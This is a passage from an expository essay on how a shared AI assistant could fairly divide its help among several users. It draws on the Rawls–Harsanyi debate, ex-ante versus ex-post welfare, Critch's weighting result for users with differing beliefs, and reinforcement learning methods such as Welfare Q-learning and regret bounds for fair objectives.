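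These principles apply to what Rawls calls the basic structure of society, meaning its constitution and main economic and social institutions. They distribute "primary goods" and don't compare people's satisfaction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* lists these goods, which include basic freedoms, opportunities, the powers that come with a job or office, money, and social conditions that support self-respect. Rawls chose them because people need them for almost any plan of life.

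Why would people behind the veil care so much about the worst position? Rawls gives three conditions under which it is rational to choose the option with the best worst case:

- The chooser has no sound basis for estimating probabilities.
- The guaranteed minimum is acceptable, and the chooser cares relatively little about getting more.
- The other options could lead to results that the chooser couldn't accept.

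He later said that the argument depends mostly on the last two conditions. The choice of a basic structure is also permanent and affects everything a person will be able to do. Someone who gambled and ended up without freedom of religion, for example, couldn't choose again.

In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) calls maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices "two very different things". He also has arguments that don't depend on uncertainty. One concerns what the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the strains of commitment. People must choose principles they could willingly live by, and those at the bottom would find it hard to accept sacrifices made so that better-off people could have more.

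Another argument appeals to reciprocity. In *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, Otsuka (2025) explains that Rawls's later defence of the difference principle measures gains from an equal division of income and wealth. Gains measured from an unequal starting point would reflect bargaining advantages created by past injustice.

### Harsanyi's reply

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, accepts the idea of choosing without knowing one's position but rejects maximin as the way to choose. His example is a New Yorker offered a tedious, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and the plane might crash. Maximin requires staying in New York, however small the chance of a crash. Harsanyi says that anyone who lived by this rule could never cross a street.

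His alternative is to give the chooser an equal chance of being each person in society. A chooser who maximises expected utility will then prefer the arrangement with the highest average utility. A chooser with a 50% chance of being Ana and a 50% chance of being Ben has an expected utility of 5x + 2(1 − x), which is largest when Ana gets the whole week.

Harsanyi replies to the objection that probabilities have no place behind the veil of ignorance by arguing that people can't avoid them. Anyone who picks one of two bets on an election reveals something about how likely they think each result is. Similarly, someone who follows maximin behaves as if they were certain, or nearly certain, to end up in the worst position. He sees no justification for that degree of pessimism.

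The veil alone doesn't determine which rule to use. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four rules for choosing when no probabilities are available. Harsanyi's rule treats each position as equally likely and gives Ana the whole week, while maximin gives her 29%. Leonard Savage's rule minimises the largest regret, meaning the shortfall from the best result available to the person one turns out to be. If Ana's share is x, her regret is 10(1 − x) and Ben's is 4x. These are equal at x = 5/7, so she gets 71%. Leonid Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of the best and worst positions. For two people, this is the generalised Gini rule if the worst position has at least half the weight.

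Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the disagreement is fundamentally moral and that neither side has simply made an error in decision theory. Rawls's model expresses an ideal of reciprocity between separate people, while Harsanyi's expresses an impersonal concern for the total. This seems right, and it means an assistant's designer can't settle the disagreement by finding the correct theory of choice under uncertainty.

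Harsanyi's more damaging examples are about ethics. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully with the drug, while the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer. Under the difference principle, the doctor should treat the cancer patient, who is worse off. Harsanyi thinks it is common sense to treat the healthier patient, whom the drug would help more.

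Rawls answered that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and isn't meant to tell doctors how to treat their patients. Harsanyi calls this "a singularly inept defense". Harsanyi's examples work just as well for a country allocating medical staff among hundreds of thousands of patients, and he asks how many people must be involved before a different morality applies.

### From institutions to an assistant's week

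Harsanyi is right that the number of people can't determine whether maximin applies. But Rawls can limit it to high-stakes choices that people can't revise later, which would exclude most of an assistant's decisions. Ana and Ben can renegotiate next week. Losing a few hours of help with slides isn't intolerable, and Ana probably cares a good deal about the difference between 2.86 and 10. Rawls said that maximin is not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty.

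The argument has more force when an assistant controls something that people can't do without, such as Ben's medication reminders or a town's medical appointments. Even then, it is a better argument for a guaranteed minimum than for maximin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls uses the maximin argument mainly to defend basic liberties and a social minimum, and the argument no longer favours the difference principle once every option includes those protections.

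An assistant could apply this directly by guaranteeing each person a minimum and then maximising the total. A minimum of 2 each allows splits from x = 0.2 to x = 0.5, and the total is largest at (5, 2). With a minimum of 1 each, the total is largest at (7.5, 1). Someone still has to choose the minimum and decide what a unit is worth to each person, but the assistant no longer has to make Ana and Ben equally well off.

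The reciprocity argument also carries over, but its result differs from maximin in utilities. An hour of the assistant's time is the closest thing here to a primary good. If Ana and Ben start with 20 hours each, no other split benefits them both, so they stay at (5, 2). An unequal split would be justified if four extra hours on Ana's tasks produced a tool that doubled what the assistant could do for Ben in each of his remaining 16 hours. Counting hours avoids having to compare satisfaction, but it ignores the difference between urgent and trivial work.

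Strains of commitment can count against maximin too. If Ana has her own assistant worth 4 to her, she will leave a shared one that gives her 2.86. Guaranteeing her 4 and then applying maximin gives Ana 4 and Ben 2.4, which is still more than Ben gets from the even split.

### The user who is hard to please

Suppose Ben is so hard to satisfy that a whole week of help is worth only 0.4 to him. Maximin then gives him 96% of the week, because he needs that much to be as well off as Ana. If a new source of dissatisfaction kept him below her even with all 40 hours, he would get every hour that improved his mood at all. In Harsanyi's example, a very expensive treatment would slightly improve one severely disabled person's condition, but society could pay for it only by denying others a higher education. The difference principle requires the treatment no matter how many others lose out.

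Users could also exploit this rule. If Ben convinces the assistant that he values his tasks half as much as he really does, Ana's share falls from 29% to 17%. He loses nothing by complaining, and the assistant can't easily check how satisfied he is.

A defender of maximin can reply that some people who are hard to satisfy are badly off through no fault of their own. If Ben gets little from each hour because an illness makes every task take ten times as long, the rule is meant to give him extra help. But an assistant that sees only low ratings can't tell whether a user is ill, is fussy, or uses the rating scale differently from others.

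Rawls's reply is to stop measuring satisfaction. If the assistant equalises hours, Ben gets 20 however fussy he is, so he gains nothing by complaining. However, he also gets 20 if he is ill, when he may need far more. Scaling utilities from 0 to 1 has the same advantage and fault. The generalised Gini rule with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 overcorrects by giving Ana the whole week, because she loses 25 times as much as Ben gains from each hour moved to him, and the rule allows a ratio of at most nine.

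A workable compromise is to equalise hours by default and allow more for needs the assistant can verify, such as a disability or a deadline. This doesn't respond to everything that makes a person badly off, as maximin is meant to, but the assistant could apply maximin only as well as its information allowed.

### How many people lose, and how much

Maximin ignores everyone above the minimum. Suppose an assistant serves 100 people, and its current policy gives one of them a utility of 1 and the others 10 each. A new policy would give everyone 1.01. Maximin and leximin both choose the new policy, even though 99 people lose 8.99 each and one person gains only 0.01.

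The usual defence of putting the worst-off first is that fairness compares people one at a time, so many small complaints shouldn't outweigh a single serious one. This doesn't help here, because each of the 99 people loses about 900 times as much as the one person gains. Rawls held that sacrificing one person's interests for a greater total treats that person merely as a means. Harsanyi answers that denying someone a resource they never owned isn't using them, and that if it were, sacrificing the others' important needs to one person's trivial need would be worse.

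Putting the worst-off user first is easier to defend when each loss is small. If raising one user's utility from 1 to 2 lowers a thousand others' from 10 to 9.5, the total falls by 499, but nobody loses as much as the worst-off user gains, and everyone else is still far ahead. Many people would accept this if it let a blind user operate the assistant at all.

How often such conflicts occur is an empirical question. Harsanyi himself thought that maximin and the average lead to similar conclusions in most situations. He also thought maximin could be a useful approximation in problems such as setting income taxes, because it depends less on detailed comparisons between people and on the exact shape of their utility functions. For the same reason, it might suit an assistant with poor estimates of its users' utilities, provided the assistant can identify who is worst off.

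When the objectives do conflict, the designer must specify how much priority the worst-off user has under the generalised Gini rule. In the example with a thousand small losses, the rule accepts the change only if that user has more than a third of the total weight. The Nash product rejects the change because doubling one person's utility doesn't make up for a thousand people losing 5% each.

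## Must the assistant be fair every time, or only on average?

A policy that involves chance can give two people equal expected utilities even though every outcome leaves one of them with nothing. Fan and colleagues give an example with two users. One policy tosses a fair coin and produces either (1, 0) or (0, 1). Each user expects 0.5, so the Nash social welfare of their expected utilities is 0.5. But one user always gets zero, so the Nash social welfare of the actual outcome is always zero. Another policy gives both users slightly less than 0.5, such as 0.49, every time.

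To compare the two policies, let G be the list of total rewards, or returns, that people actually receive in one run of a policy, and let W be a welfare function such as the geometric mean. The designer can combine them in two ways:

- The welfare of expected returns, W(E[G]), averages each person's returns over all possible runs and then applies W. The coin toss scores 0.5 and the steady policy 0.49.
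- Expected welfare, E[W(G)], applies W to each run and then averages the scores. The coin toss scores 0 and the steady policy 0.49.

If W is concave, the welfare of expected returns is at least as high as expected welfare. Concave means that the average of two outcomes always scores at least as much as the average of their scores. Jensen's inequality extends this to any number of outcomes with any probabilities. Suppose a coin decides whether Ana gets 80% of the week or 20%. The outcomes are (8, 0.8) and (2, 3.2), and each has a Nash social welfare of about 2.53, so expected welfare is also about 2.53. The average outcome is (5, 2), so the welfare of expected returns is about 3.16. For the utilitarian sum, the two measures are always equal, so a utilitarian never has to choose between them.

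Expected welfare can also rank choices differently under formulas that rank single outcomes in the same order, such as the product of two utilities, its square root and its logarithm. Suppose the choice is between (4, 1) for certain and a coin toss between (9, 1) and (1, 1). The average product is 5 for the toss and 4 for the certain outcome. The average square root is 2 for both, and the average logarithm is higher for the certain outcome. A designer who picks a formula for expected welfare is therefore also choosing how much risk the group should take.

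### Which average should count?

Fan and colleagues maximise expected welfare so that a policy that is unfair in every run doesn't count as fair. In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) disagree, arguing that only the welfare of expected returns can properly guarantee fair treatment.

*Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) uses an example by Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico to show that equal prospects and equal results can conflict. One policy always gives two people utilities of (3, 1), and another tosses a coin between (4, 0) and (0, 4). Expected Nash welfare is 1.73 for the first policy and zero for the coin toss, so maximising it means favouring the same person every time, even though the toss would give each person an expected utility of 2.

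A more serious problem is that maximising expected welfare can mean choosing a policy that every user likes less. In Fan and colleagues' example, both users prefer the coin toss because each expects 0.5 from it and 0.49 from the steady policy. Mongin and Pivato give a case with larger differences between outcomes. A toss between (9, 81) and (81, 9) gives each person an expected 45, while a toss between (25, 64) and (64, 25) gives each 44.5 but has the higher expected Nash welfare, 40 against 27. If these utilities come from people's choices between gambles, they already reflect how much each person dislikes risk, so it is hard to see whom the assistant would protect by choosing the second toss.

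The objection is weaker when the numbers are only rewards, such as counts of finished tasks, because the average may understate how much someone dislikes the risk of getting nothing. People may also find it hard to work together after a very unequal result. Adler and Sanchirico themselves favour judging results, and say policymakers should focus on "the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects". Mongin and Pivato note that this approach typically means putting more resources into preventing disasters, such as terrorist attacks, that would severely harm a few people.

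### Diamond's coin toss

Suppose the assistant can take on only one indivisible project this week, either Ana's, which is worth 10 to her, or Ben's, which is worth 4 to him. Either choice leaves someone with zero, so expected Nash welfare is zero whether the assistant tosses a coin or always picks Ana's. Most people would say the coin toss is fairer.

The economist Peter Diamond raised this point in 1967 against Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities. In his example, as Epstein and Segal (1992) describe it in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, a government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, A and B. The disputed premise is the independence axiom of expected utility theory. It requires that a lottery p is at least as good as a lottery q exactly when p mixed with any third lottery is at least as good as q mixed with that same lottery in the same proportions.

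Suppose giving the good to A is exactly as good as giving it to B. If each option is mixed half and half with giving the good to A, the first mixture gives A the good for certain and the second is a fair coin toss between A and B. The axiom implies that these mixtures are equally good, so the toss is no better than giving the good to A. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives B a "fair shake".

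Mongin and Pivato describe Harsanyi's two defences of the axiom. The first was that someone choosing for society should meet the ordinary standards of rational choice. Amartya Sen replied that Diamond's example calls those very standards into question. Harsanyi's second, better argument was that a "great lottery of life" had already decided who would be A and who would be B, so if everyone had the same chance of being the favoured person, a government coin toss adds nothing.

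Epstein and Segal accept that natural chance can sometimes take the place of a deliberate lottery. Nobody thinks fairness requires a lottery to redistribute people's genes after birth. But they point out that a utilitarian should be indifferent to such a lottery, while most people would think it wrong. They add that if transplants were free and safe, a utilitarian would also see no difference between leaving a patient with a failed organ and forcing a randomly chosen person to swap organs with them.

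If a shared assistant breaks ties alphabetically, Ana beats Ben every week, and it is little comfort to him that the lottery of life could have given them other names. A coin toss would give him a chance each time, and if he can check it, it also shows that the assistant isn't favouring whoever pays for it. Harsanyi could accept this second reason for using lotteries, which has a long history. After a shipwreck in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial said the victims should have been chosen by lot, partly to prevent partiality.

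Diamond's example also divides egalitarians. Those who care only about equal results have no reason to prefer the coin toss, because one person ends up with the good and the other doesn't either way. Mongin and Pivato discuss a compromise by Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, which scores each policy by the lowest of several weighted averages across people and possible results. With one set of weights, giving each person half for certain scores 0.5, tossing a fair coin for the whole scores 0.4, and always giving the whole to A scores 0.3. This ranking fits most people's intuitions, but Mongin and Pivato say it isn't clear how to choose the weights.

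### How the Nash product breaks the axiom

Expected welfare satisfies the independence axiom because it averages W like an ordinary utility function. A lottery therefore can't score higher than its best possible result. Nash bargaining instead multiplies each person's expected gain, so a lottery can score higher than any of its possible results.

Suppose the assistant has one free day, and the fallback utilities for Ana and Ben are (0, 0). Doing Ana's task would give them (3, 1), and doing Ben's would give them (1, 4). The Nash products are 3 and 4, so the assistant would pick Ben's task if it had to choose one outright. A fair coin toss gives expected utilities of (2, 2.5), whose product is 5, so the toss is better than either task by this measure.

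The product also violates the axiom in a stranger way. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a client will send Ben urgent work, which would take the whole day and produce (1, 8). The assistant must choose which task to do if the client doesn't write. Planning to do Ben's own task gives expected utilities of (1, 6), with a product of 6, while planning to do Ana's gives (2, 4.5), with a product of 9. The client's work is equally likely under both plans, yet the possibility of it reverses the choice between the two tasks.

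A defender of the Nash product can say that fairness requires this. Ben already has a good chance of a very good day, so Ana should get the day if his chance comes to nothing. The usual warning is that someone could exploit the assistant. Once the client has failed to write, the products of the remaining options are again 3 and 4, and the assistant might pay a small fee to switch from Ana's task to Ben's, abandoning its own plan. But an assistant that still counts the chance Ben had will refuse the switch, so nobody can exploit it in this way.

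Critics reply that such a rule is a decision procedure, not a preference. A preference between two tasks should depend on what the tasks are worth, but this choice depends on tasks that never arrived. A group whose preferences met Harsanyi's conditions would maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. On this view, the Nash product may be a sensible way to settle disputes, as voting can be, but it doesn't show what the group wants.

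Another reply is to describe the outcomes more fully. Doing Ana's task after Ben has had his chance is arguably a different outcome from doing it when he never had one, and an ordinary utility function can assign them different values. This preserves the axiom, but if any part of the history can count as part of the outcome, the axiom rules out very little.

The critics seem right that the product is a procedure, but this isn't much of an objection to using it in an assistant. Ana and Ben need a way to share a machine, which they can do without becoming a single rational agent. Epstein and Segal show that a preference for fair lotteries can also rest on clear axioms. In place of independence, they require that a 50–50 lottery between two equally good options is better than either if people disagree about which they prefer. They also require that if two options are equally good, a one-third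 chance of the first and a two-thirds chance of the second is as good as the reverse, and likewise for other odds. Together with standard conditions, these axioms imply that social welfare is a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. The Nash product is such a function for two people but not for three or more, so their argument doesn't support using it in larger groups.

### After the coin lands

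Suppose the assistant tosses a coin for the indivisible project and Ana wins. The utilities are then (10, 0), with a product of 0, while another toss would give expected utilities of (5, 2), with a product of 10. An assistant that recalculates after each toss will therefore keep tossing, whoever wins, and never start the project.

Epstein and Segal answer that the first toss changes what people are owed. Ana and Ben had equal claims before it, but afterwards Ben has had his chance. To show the danger of forgetting this, they describe two people who share two units of money and one indivisible unit of health, which is worth 10 to whoever gets it. Each person values one unit of money at 2 and both units at 3. The best plan under the Nash product is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so each has an expected value of 7.

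Once the coin has landed, carrying out the plan gives the winner 12 and the loser 2, with a product of 24. Giving the loser all the money instead would leave the winner with 10 and the loser with 3, with a product of 30, so an assistant that recalculates will abandon the plan. If both people know before the flip that the assistant will recalculate, they are both worse off, because each expects 6.5 instead of 7.

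The remedy is to update the welfare function as well as the facts. Epstein and Segal's correction amounts to adding to each person's payoff what they would have received if the coin had landed the other way, which is 2 for the winner and 12 for the loser. The original plan then scores (12 + 2) × (2 + 12) = 196, and giving the loser all the money scores (10 + 2) × (3 + 12) = 180. The assistant keeps to the plan because the updated function still counts the loser's chance to win.

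Always keeping to a plan is risky when something happens that nobody considered. If Ben breaks his arm the day after the toss, he and Ana may both want to change the arrangement. The assistant can let them bargain again with the existing plan as their disagreement point. They can then make any change that helps both, but Ben's injury doesn't entitle him to a change that Ana rejects, so a group that wants exceptions for emergencies should write them into the plan before the toss.

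### Who got their choice last week?

Fan and colleagues imagine an assistant that buys groceries for a household whose members like different desserts. To be fair over time, it needs to remember who got their favourite in earlier weeks. They also construct an example in which memory greatly increases expected welfare. In a version with two people, chance first gives one unit of reward to either Ana or Ben, and the assistant then gives one more unit to one of them. If it remembers who was lucky, it can always produce (1, 1), with an expected Nash welfare of 1. Without memory, it chooses the wrong person half the time on average, so its expected Nash welfare is 0.5.

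Memory makes no difference here to the welfare of expected returns. An assistant that forgets the first step and tosses a coin still gives each person an expected total of 1. In a Markov decision process, a randomised policy that uses only the current state and the time left can match the expected rewards of any policy with memory. Siddique and colleagues say that the best action depends on the rewards people have already received, but their argument is about expected welfare, and they set out to maximise the welfare of expected returns.

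When decisions repeat, the assistant can also avoid the coin by remembering whose project it took last. Suppose it takes on one indivisible project a week for ten weeks. A weekly coin toss gives Ana and Ben five projects each on average, but there is an 11% chance that one of them gets eight or more. If they take turns, each gets exactly five, so their actual results are equal as well as their expected ones.

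But taking turns is fair only over a long enough period. If the designer scores each week separately, then each week somebody gets nothing and the Nash social welfare is zero. Whether an assistant is fair "every time" therefore depends on how long a period the designer scores. A few weeks is probably reasonable for office work, but Ben shouldn't have to wait until autumn for help he needs in spring.

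A long memory also creates a problem when someone joins. Suppose Ana and Ben have each had 200 hours of help when a new colleague arrives with none. An assistant that maximises the product of everyone's hours to date will work only for the newcomer for the next five weeks. Counting everyone's hours from the date the newcomer joined avoids this.

### When users expect different things

Ana and Ben have so far agreed about the probabilities. Critch shows that when users have different beliefs, even equal weights that never change can be a mistake. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) explain his result with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, and neither cares about the colour for its own sake.

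Cutting the cake in half gives each of them 20. Suppose the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, in effect settling a bet between them. Each now expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy. Its Nash product is also higher, at 729 compared with 400.

No fixed weights can produce this policy. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, maximising the weighted sum after seeing the cake gives Bob all of it when r is below 1/3, splits it equally when r is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives Alice all of it when r is above 2/3, whatever the cake's colour. At the two boundaries the robot could use the colour to break ties, but one person would still expect no more than 20.

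Critch proves that a policy is Pareto optimal only if, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, it maximises the following expression at each step:

w₁ P₁(o) E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂ P₂(o) E₂[U₂ | o]

Here o is everything the machine has observed so far, and Pᵢ(o) is the probability that person i gave to those observations in advance, allowing for the machine's own actions. Eᵢ[Uᵢ | o] is that person's expected utility according to their own beliefs. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, Alice's weight is multiplied by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. Giving her the whole cake then scores 27, halving it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. These factors multiply across observations, so after three independent observations that Alice thought 90% likely and Bob thought 10% likely, her weight is 729 times his.

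The calculation resembles Bayesian updating, in which evidence changes how much to trust each forecast, but here the evidence also changes how much weight the machine gives each person's interests. Alice and Bob start with equal weights and equal expectations, and may end with the machine working almost entirely for one of them. An auditor who arrived late would need to see the original agreement to distinguish this from favouritism. Any rule that fixes people's weights or guarantees them equal shares at every moment will sometimes rule out a policy that both would have chosen at the start.

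It is less clear that the assistant should give them what they would have chosen. If the true probability of a red cake is p, the bet's expected value is 30p for Alice and 30(1 − p) for Bob. The total is 30 for every p, but halving the cake gives a total of 40, so at least one of them would be better off with half. They both accept the bet only because they disagree about p, which is a good reason to give their agreement less weight. Mongin and Pivato discuss such cases under the name "spurious unanimity".

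Gilboa, Schmeidler and Dov Samet proposed respecting unanimous preferences only when people agree on the probabilities that matter to the choice. Their rule leads to a weighted sum of people's utilities, evaluated with an average of their beliefs. With equal weights and a simple average, the robot would treat each colour as 50% likely and cut the cake in half.

Averaging beliefs can still give badly wrong answers when people have different information. In an office version of Mongin and Pivato's example, Ana and Ben both think a client has a 49% chance of visiting on Monday, 49% on Wednesday and 2% on Tuesday. Ana then learns that the visit won't be on Wednesday, and Ben learns that it won't be on Monday. Each now gives Tuesday a probability of about 4%, so the average is also about 4%, even though their combined information shows that the visit is on Tuesday.

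Critch sets this problem aside by assuming in his theorem that the two people know each other's beliefs and still disagree. He leaves for future work the exchange of information and the danger that people will misreport their beliefs to gain influence. An assistant with access to both calendars can at least share the relevant facts, with permission, before it treats a disagreement as a bet. If Ana and Ben still disagree and want to bet some of their hours on it, the assistant can let them, but a limit on the stakes would keep Ben from losing the whole week over one bad forecast.

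## How can a reinforcement learning agent optimise these objectives?

Ana and Ben's week has only one unknown, the fraction x, so we can find the best split with a little algebra. An assistant that also waits for replies, reschedules meetings and recovers from mistakes must make a separate decision in every situation it might reach. Suppose it knows everyone's rewards in each situation. If the objective is the total, it can add everyone's rewards together at each step and use ordinary reinforcement learning. The minimum and the Nash product don't add up over time in this way. How much harder they are to optimise depends on whether the designer scores people's expected returns or averages the welfare of each run.

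### Planning how often to do each thing

The welfare of expected returns is easier to optimise if the assistant plans how often it will take each action in each state. Let qₕ(s, a) be the probability that it is in state s at step h and takes action a. These probabilities make up the policy's occupancy measure, q. Person i's utility is the sum of qₕ(s, a) × rᵢ(s, a) over all steps, states and actions, which is a linear function of q.

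The assistant can't choose q freely. The probabilities at the first step must match its starting state, and the probability of being in a state s′ at the next step must equal the probability of arriving there:

Σ over a of qₕ₊₁(s′, a) = Σ over s and a of qₕ(s, a) × P(s′ | s, a)

These conditions are linear equations, so the possible occupancy measures form a convex set. Once the assistant has the best q, it can recover a policy by taking action a in state s at step h with probability qₕ(s, a) divided by the sum of qₕ(s, a′) over all actions a′.

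Maximin then becomes a linear program, which Mandal and Gan write with one extra variable, v. The assistant chooses q and v to maximise v while keeping every person's utility at least v. Ana and Ben's 40 hours give 80 probabilities, but only Ana's average share, x, matters, so the program reduces to maximising v subject to 10x ≥ v and 4(1 − x) ≥ v. The solution is again x = 2/7.

For Nash welfare, the assistant maximises log U₁ + … + log Uₙ over the same set. This function is concave in q, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. The generalised Gini rule equals the lowest weighted sum over all ways of assigning its weights to people, so maximising it is also a linear program. The direct version has one constraint for each ordering of the group, or about 3.6 million for ten people, but a standard reformulation needs only about n².

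These programs ignore everything about a policy except its averages, so taking turns and tossing a coin every hour score the same.

### The least favourable weights

The lowest utility in a group is also the lowest weighted average of the group's utilities, because the weights can all go on the worst-off person. Maximin is therefore a game in which one player chooses a policy to raise the weighted average and an opponent chooses weights to lower it. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, it doesn't matter who goes first:

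max over q of (min over w of Σ wᵢUᵢ) = min over w of (max over q of Σ wᵢUᵢ)

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. If Ana's weight is w, the best weighted sum is the larger of 10w and 4(1 − w). The opponent minimises this by choosing w = 2/7, so the least favourable weights are 2/7 on Ana and 5/7 on Ben. The best weighted sum is then 20/7, or about 2.86, which is also the maximin value.

The weights are useful as a check, because no policy has a weighted average above 2.86 at these weights, so none can give both people more than that. But the weights can't be used to find the right split, because every split has the same weighted average under them.

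Mandal and Gan turn the game into a learning algorithm. In each episode, one part of the algorithm learns a policy for the current weighted reward, while the other adjusts the weights to lower that policy's weighted reward. In a crude version for Ana and Ben, the assistant would give Ana the whole week whenever her weight was above 2/7 and give it to Ben whenever it was below. In the long run, Ana would get about 29% of the weeks, which is the maximin share, but each week would still go entirely to one person.

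### Why expected welfare needs a memory

Reinforcement learning usually relies on the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the best continuation. This works for a sum of rewards because past rewards add the same amount to every continuation, so they don't affect which one is best. A curved welfare function can make the best continuation depend on past rewards.

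*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) gives an example in which two users have received rewards of (10, 0) so far. One remaining action adds (0, 10) and the other adds (5, 5). Counting only future rewards, the second action is better, with a Nash welfare of 5 compared with 0. Counting past rewards too, the totals are (10, 10) and (15, 5), so the first action is better, with a Nash welfare of 10 compared with about 8.7. The paper's own example uses a generalised Gini rule instead of Nash welfare, and the ranking reverses in the same way.

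In Fan and colleagues' example, an agent that doesn't track who has already been lucky scores half as much as one that does when there are two people, and 1/n as much when there are n. Adding everyone's running total to the state would make the Bellman equation valid again, but the number of states grows quickly with the number of people. There are 41 ways to divide 40 hours between two people, 135,751 ways to divide them among five, and more than two billion ways to divide them among ten.

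### Welfare Q-learning

Fan and colleagues propose a cheaper method. Standard Q-learning builds a table from experience, with one number for how good each action is in each state. Their version, Welfare Q-learning, stores a list of n numbers, which estimate how much each user will receive from that point on. It works like this, leaving aside the discounting of later rewards:

1. Start the episode with a running total of zero for every user.
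2. For each available action, add its table entry to the running totals and compute the welfare of the result. Take the action with the highest welfare, or occasionally a random one to explore.
3. Observe what each user receives and which state comes next.
4. In the new state, find the action whose table entry has the highest welfare by itself, ignoring the running totals.
5. Move the entry for the action just taken a small step towards the rewards received plus the entry found in step 4.
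6. Add the rewards to the running totals and go back to step 2.

Suppose one hour is left, and the agent has already worked 20 hours for Ana and 19 for Ben. Another hour for Ana would make the Nash product 5.25 × 1.9 = 9.975, and an hour for Ben would make it 5 × 2 = 10, so the agent works for Ben. Without the running totals, both actions would score zero, because each gives one person nothing in that hour.

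The shortcut in step 4 keeps the table small, but the resulting estimates describe an agent that ignores the running totals after its next action. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the method is therefore not guaranteed to find the best policy.

They claim to prove that the table always converges to a unique fixed point, a table that the average update leaves unchanged. This isn't true in general. Suppose an assistant chooses forever between a task worth 1 to Ana and a task worth 1 to Ben, with later rewards discounted. If the table predicted that only Ana's tasks would follow, the predicted product would be zero. Starting with one of Ben's tasks would give a higher product, so the next update would change the prediction. A table that predicted only Ben's tasks would fail for the same reason, and no other table could be a fixed point.

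The proof assumes that a small change in the table causes only a small change in the prediction. But when two actions have almost equal welfare, a tiny change in the table can switch the agent from one to the other, and so change who it expects to benefit. The problem disappears if the state includes the time left, as in Ana and Ben's week, and the agent has a fixed rule for ties. The agent can then work backwards from the last hour.

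### Hard even to approximate

Better algorithms can't remove all of the difficulty. Fan and colleagues show that maximising expected Nash welfare is at least as hard as dividing indivisible goods to maximise the product of people's utilities. In their construction, each item is a state, and the agent visits the items in order and chooses who gets each one. That person receives a reward equal to the item's value to them. The policy with the highest expected Nash welfare therefore gives the division with the largest product.

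Euiwoong Lee proved in 2017 that this division problem is APX-hard. This means that, unless P = NP, there is a fixed factor within which no efficient algorithm can always approximate the best score. The difficulty comes from having to give each item to one person, not from learning, since nothing in the construction is random or unknown. When the designer scores expected returns instead, the assistant can give each person a probability of getting each item, and the concave program solves the problem efficiently.

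With two or three users, an assistant can still get arbitrarily close to the best policy by rounding each user's running total and adding the rounded totals to the state. For a large group, this takes too much computation.

### Taxis and treasure

Fan and colleagues tested Welfare Q-learning in two small grid worlds. In one, a taxi serves several routes, can carry only one passenger at a time and earns 30 points for each delivery. Each route counts as a user. They compared the method with three alternatives:

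- fixed weights on the users, chosen by searching for the weights with the best Nash welfare
- the same learned table used without running totals
- a rotation among policies that each serve one user, with the best switching interval, 227 steps, also found by search

Averaged over 50 runs, Welfare Q-learning had the highest Nash welfare and the second-highest total reward. Fixed weights had the highest total reward but the lowest Nash welfare, because the agent favoured the short routes. The rotation came close to Welfare Q-learning, so a well-timed rotation may be almost as good as a special algorithm if users' tasks don't interact, as with Ana and Ben.

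The rota did worse in the other world, where the agent collects gold, gems and swords that appear at random, because an agent working only on gold walks past a sword beside it. With fixed weights, the agent neglected swords, and when the researchers raised the value of a sword to 50, it collected swords and neglected gems. The Nash agent collected a similar mix in both cases. Learning was slower with more users. None of the baselines maximised the welfare of expected returns, so the experiments don't show how much the harder objective gains over the easier one.

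### Learning an unfamiliar environment

An assistant often doesn't know what its actions will lead to. Mandal and Gan study an agent that knows everyone's rewards, which lie between 0 and 1 per step, but must learn the transition probabilities. It has T episodes of H steps each, in an environment with S states and A actions. Its regret is the gap between the welfare of the best policy and the welfare of the policy it used, summed over all episodes.

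Their algorithm is optimistic. It keeps a range of plausible transition probabilities, finds the combination of plausible model and policy with the highest welfare, follows that policy for an episode and then narrows the range. If the optimism is justified, the users do well. If it isn't, the agent learns something that corrects the model. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

| Objective | Regret of the algorithm, at most | Regret of any algorithm in the hardest cases, at least |
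|---|---|---|
| Nash product | n Hⁿ⁺¹ S √(AT) | n (H/2)ⁿ √(SAT) |
| Minimum | H² S √(AT) | √(HSAT) |
| Generalised Gini | H² S √(AT) | √(HSAT) |

All of the regret bounds grow with the square root of the number of episodes, T, so the bound on average regret per episode halves when T quadruples. The Nash bounds also grow exponentially with the number of people, n, while the others don't depend on n.

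The difference comes from how errors in the agent's utility estimates affect each objective. If the agent misjudges each person's utility by at most δ, the minimum changes by at most δ, however many people there are. In a product, the other people's utilities multiply each person's error. Each utility can be as large as H, so one person's error can change the product by as much as δHⁿ⁻¹, and all n people's errors together change it by at most nδHⁿ⁻¹.

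Mandal and Gan also give a tighter bound for the minimum, H S √(AT), under a weaker definition of regret. This definition compares the best possible minimum with the worst-off person's total over all episodes. It suits people who care only about their long-run total, and it allows an assistant to devote whole weeks to one person, as in the game over weights.

### How much of this is the unit of measurement?

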